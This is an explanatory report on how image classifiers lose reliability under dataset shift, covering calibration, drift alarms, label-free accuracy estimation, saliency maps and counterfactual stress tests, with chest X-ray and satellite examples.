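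Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks. They found that improving calibration (the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy) on unfamiliar images often worsened it on familiar ones. Broad pretraining helped, and averaging several pretrained networks gave the best results. For a single network, the most effective correction was fitted on images that included a few photographs of unrelated textures. A developer can therefore reduce overconfidence in advance, but cannot tell from familiar images alone how much will remain on unfamiliar ones.

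### Five measures of reliability

Confidence is only one aspect of reliability, and a model may do well on one aspect but badly on another. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) reports a Stanford study of more than 500 models, funded by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers tested models that identify animals in wildlife photographs, cancer in tissue samples and land use in satellite images. They gave each model five scores, where 1 is the best possible.

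| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Familiar accuracy | Share of correct answers on new images from the training distribution |
| Robustness to shift | Accuracy on shifted images divided by familiar accuracy, averaged over three shifts |
| Robustness to attack | Accuracy on deliberately altered images divided by familiar accuracy |
| Calibration | 1 minus twice the average expected calibration error |
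| Detection of foreign images | AUC for telling the task's own images from unrelated ones |

For most pairs of measures, one score accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other (R² below 0.2). Robustness to shift and calibration tended to rise together on all three tasks, though mainly among pretrained models. Accuracy on familiar data had a weak negative relationship with robustness to attack.

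Corso and colleagues explain the low correlations by underspecification. Many different parameter settings fit the training images equally well, and training does not determine which one the network ends up with. Two networks that are equally accurate on familiar images can therefore respond very differently to fog or to an attack. Some techniques also affect only one measure. Adjusting T, for example, changes a network's confidence but not its answers, so it cannot improve accuracy.

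Other techniques helped more widely. Combining up to five models raised the average of the five scores by 0.12, and adapting pretrained models raised it by 0.08. According to CSET's summary, training on edited copies of images gave no clear improvement in calibration, but the technical paper reports that the best of these models improved most in calibration. The team subtracted each family of techniques' average before calculating the correlations, so the low correlations exclude differences between families. They show that the measures vary separately among similar models, which is compatible with some techniques improving several measures at once.

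The average can hide a serious weakness, since a model with four perfect scores and one zero would still get 0.8. CSET advises against a single technical specification for reliability. A buyer who sets a minimum precision and recall, as US Special Operations Command did, learns little about whether the model's confidence will remain reliable at sea.

### When familiar accuracy predicts unfamiliar accuracy

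More encouragingly, models that are more accurate on familiar images are usually more accurate on unfamiliar ones too. *Accuracy on the Line* found this strong correlation in satellite and wildlife images, across network designs, training times and amounts of training data. This is consistent with the Stanford study, which measured robustness as accuracy on unfamiliar images divided by accuracy on familiar ones. A model that scores 50% on familiar images and 40% on unfamiliar ones has a robustness of 0.8, and so does a more accurate model that scores 60% and 48%.

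An agency choosing between satellite classifiers can therefore reasonably start with the one that is most accurate on familiar images, but it still won't know how far accuracy will fall on unfamiliar ones. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue samples from new hospitals.

Wrong labels can even reverse the relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) demonstrates this on a version of Functional Map of the World with noisy labels and a misleading correlation built in. Among networks trained long enough to fit the wrong labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar images did worse on unfamiliar ones. Stopping training earlier restored the usual pattern. Chest X-ray datasets have both noisy labels and shortcuts, so a hospital has more reason to be cautious about relying on this relationship.

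In Zhang and colleagues' study, the network with the higher AUC for pneumothorax at Stanford (0.935 against 0.914) had the lower AUC in Boston (0.810 against 0.836). The confidence intervals overlap at both hospitals, so chance could explain the reversal.

A hospital may also be able to rank models using its own unlabelled images. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) tried this with six pretrained chest X-ray models, and its rankings had a correlation of up to 0.943 with the true ones. With six models, 0.943 means that only two adjacent models were in the wrong order. But even a correct ranking does not show whether the best model is good enough to use.

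### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled images

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a simple way to estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled images. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence, uses labelled images from a familiar setting to find a confidence threshold. The tester chooses the threshold so that the share of these images above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. The share of new images above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy in the new setting.

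In this invented example, the model is right on eight of ten familiar images, so the tester sets the threshold at 0.80, which eight of the images score above.

| Images | Confidence, from highest to lowest | Above 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, eight correct | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62 | 8 |
| New, no labels | 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.79, 0.76, 0.70, 0.64, 0.55 | 5 |

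The estimated accuracy on the new images is 50%, whereas taking the model's average confidence at face value would have given 80%. The method estimates only the total number of correct answers, so the eight images above the threshold need not be the eight that the model got right. In tests on several kinds of shift, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. For example, a hospital's new X-rays might contain more faint shadows than the training images did. If only the mix of images has changed, a shadow indicates pneumonia as often as before, but if pneumonia has become more common, a shadow indicates it more often. The unlabelled images can be the same in both cases even though the model's accuracy differs. Choosing the right estimate therefore requires outside knowledge,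 such as whether the hospital has changed its scanner or an outbreak has begun.

The method also depends on confidence falling when accuracy does. It would have given a useful warning in the Air Force test only if far fewer images had exceeded the threshold after the change of sensor, which is doubtful because confidence was still at 90%.

### Drift alarms

Drift alarms have a more modest aim, which is to detect that incoming images differ from the training images. The Pentagon's testing tools include several. One common test takes a feature such as brightness and compares the share of images below each possible value x in the two sets:

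gap = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_training(x)|

If half the training images but 80% of the new ones fall below some brightness, the gap between the two sets is at least 0.3. With 1,000 images in each set, a gap of about 0.06 is enough to trigger an alarm at the usual 5% significance level. At that level, a daily test would raise about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed.

Another kind of alarm uses a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart. According to DataEval, an AUC near 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish them, while an AUC near 1 means the sets are very different. This alarm would probably go off at almost any new hospital, since networks can identify the source of a chest X-ray almost perfectly. It would not show whether the model had become less accurate there.

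Alarms based on the model's confidence do not go off when a change leaves its predictions as certain as before. This avoids many unnecessary alarms, but it also misses errors made with high confidence. The table gives the likely result of four changes.

| Change | Alarm based on images | Alarm based on confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lighting that the model handles well | Goes off | Stays silent | Unchanged |
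| Fog that makes the model unsure | Goes off | Goes off | Falls |
| New sensor, but the model stays confident | Goes off | Stays silent | Falls |
| New labelling rule for the same images | Stays silent | Stays silent | Falls |

Changes that affect only a small group of images can also go undetected. If vehicles under nets make up 2% of the new images and nothing else changes, they can move the gap by at most 0.02, too little to set off the alarm with 1,000 images in each set. A much larger sample would detect them, but it would also set off the alarm for trivial differences, such as a gap of 0.002 with a million images in each set. DataEval therefore recommends also scoring each image separately for how unusual it is. That may catch the netted vehicles if their scores are high enough, though good camouflage looks like ordinary ground.

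An alarm is best treated as a reason to label some of the new images, and the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model still works.

### Heatmaps as error flags

Many products display a heatmap, called a saliency map, beside the model's answer for each image, in the hope that a doctor will distrust a finding if the map shows that the model relied on the wrong part of the picture. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this idea in November in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a newer design, a vision transformer, on ChestX-ray14, and examined 303,768 decisions by each network on X-rays from the original hospital, Stanford and Hanoi.

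The team measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest:

concentration = share of the heatmap inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the heatmap, the concentration is 1.6. The team then measured how well this number separated correct alarms from false ones, using AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They compared the concentration with the confidence margin, which is how far the model's score is above its alarm threshold. These are the results for the convolutional network.

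| Hospital | Heatmap alone | Confidence margin alone | Change from adding the heatmap to a confidence-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (NIH) | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Heatmaps were almost useless for finding errors at the two American hospitals. They were somewhat informative in Hanoi, but adding them to the detector made it worse there. The detector had learned from the original hospital that predictions with concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, but in Hanoi they were more often right. Refitting the detector with local labels did not help it find false alarms. For the vision transformer, adding heatmaps made almost no difference at any hospital.

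When something in the chest resembles disease, it can cause a false alarm whose heatmap looks as plausible as a correct one. The same would be true of a network that relied on chest drains, which also lie inside the chest. The convolutional network's heatmap shows where in the image the evidence for the model's score lies, so it is not an independent check on that score.

Confidence worked better but was far from reliable. In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's alarms were false. Keeping only the more confident half of these alarms reduced this to 42%, but would also have discarded about a third of the correct ones. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists use heatmaps. Many of the original hospital's labels are unreliable, but the Stanford and Hanoi labels came from panels of radiologists, so bad labels cannot explain the poor results there.

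Heatmaps may still help developers find a shortcut by comparing many images. Zhang and colleagues found that one network's heatmaps highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of 18 confident, correct pneumothorax alarms and in all eight confident false alarms. A doctor could not have told from one such heatmap whether the alarm was correct.

### Generated "what if" X-rays

Another approach is to predict failures before a model is used on a new scanner. Testers have usually blurred or brightened existing images, but real scanners differ in more complicated ways. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (May 2026), Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trained a generator to redraw an X-ray as if another scanner had taken it. The generator encodes the image, changes the recorded scanner type and produces a new image, keeping most of the anatomy the same. It can also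 change the patient's recorded sex.

The team trained pneumonia classifiers on PadChest images from one make of scanner or one sex. They measured how much average precision changed on generated images and on real images from the other group, after matching the real groups for age and prevalence. The table compares the changes predicted from the generated images with the changes on real images.

| Change | Correlation using generated images | Correlation using the best simple edit | Direction predicted correctly by generated images |
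|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Sex | 0.85 | About 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |

Tests on the generated images predicted that classifiers would perform better when moved from one make of scanner to the other, and worse when moved the opposite way. For the move that lowered performance, the predictions had an average error of 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at least 0.041 for predictions based on simple image edits. For the move that improved performance, blurring the images gave equally accurate predictions. In a separate test on mammograms, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.69, and the predictions underestimated some of the drops.

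The 0.93 partly reflects the opposite effects of the two scanner changes. Kendall's τ, which measures how well the predictions ranked the results, was only 0.49. If every classifier improved under one scanner change and declined under the other, predicting just those rises and falls correctly would account for at least that much agreement, and the method would have ranked classifiers facing the same change no better than chance. In this experiment, the method was therefore better at identifying the risky scanner change than at choosing the best classifier for it.

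The generator also needs images from the new scanner, although they do not need disease labels. It suits a hospital that is buying a machine already in use elsewhere, but it cannot simulate a sensor without images from it. Because the team matched the groups for disease prevalence, the results do not cover changes in prevalence.

### Do models fail abruptly or gradually?

The Air Force result is often cited as an example of brittle AI. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, calls algorithms brittle when they cannot adapt outside a narrow set of assumptions. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, argues that this description is wrong because accuracy usually falls gradually as images get worse, and because it was never high enough for safety-critical use.

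Lohn altered 1,000 everyday photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkness and covered areas, each at ten levels of severity. He then tested five networks on them without retraining. Accuracy mostly declined step by step as severity increased, though the shape of the decline varied. Covering many small patches reduced accuracy more than covering one large patch of about the same total area.

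Lohn also compares networks with the failure rates that industries allow. The least strict aviation standard he considers permits about one failure in 1,000 hours. If every error counts as a failure, a network that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet that standard. At 99% accuracy, it would make 360 errors an hour. Lohn recognises that a system can be more reliable than its parts, for example if it has independent sensors or a person can step in. Even so, a gradual decline in accuracy is of little help if accuracy was too low to begin with.

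Newer evidence supports Lohn on reliability. The Thai chest X-ray model, one of the better recent examples, still missed 17.8% of cases at new hospitals. The evidence on gradual decline is more mixed. Satellite classifiers lost accuracy gradually as their images became more recent. But Lohn changed one factor at a time, and *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) points out that real conditions often combine several effects. A camera in poor light may use a longer exposure, a wider aperture and higher sensitivity, which together can cause motion blur, a shallow depth of field and noise. Results from testing each effect separately do not easily carry over to such images.

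A fixed alarm threshold can also turn a moderate change in scores into a sudden failure. At Stanford, Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network still ranked patients for fluid in the lungs reasonably well, with an AUC above 0.82. But its recall fell from 42% at the original hospital to 0.8%, or one case in 121, because nearly all the scores had dropped below the old threshold. A graph of AUC would not reveal this failure. Choosing a new threshold on local images could restore many of the lost alarms.

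Large failures take fewer labelled images to detect than small ones. Suppose a unit expects its model to be right 90% of the time and labels ten new images from different scenes. If the true accuracy is 25%, as in the Air Force test, the model has a 98% chance of getting five or fewer right. A model that was still 90% accurate would do that badly only about once in 600 tries. Reliably detecting a decline from 90% to 85% would take about 250 labelled images.
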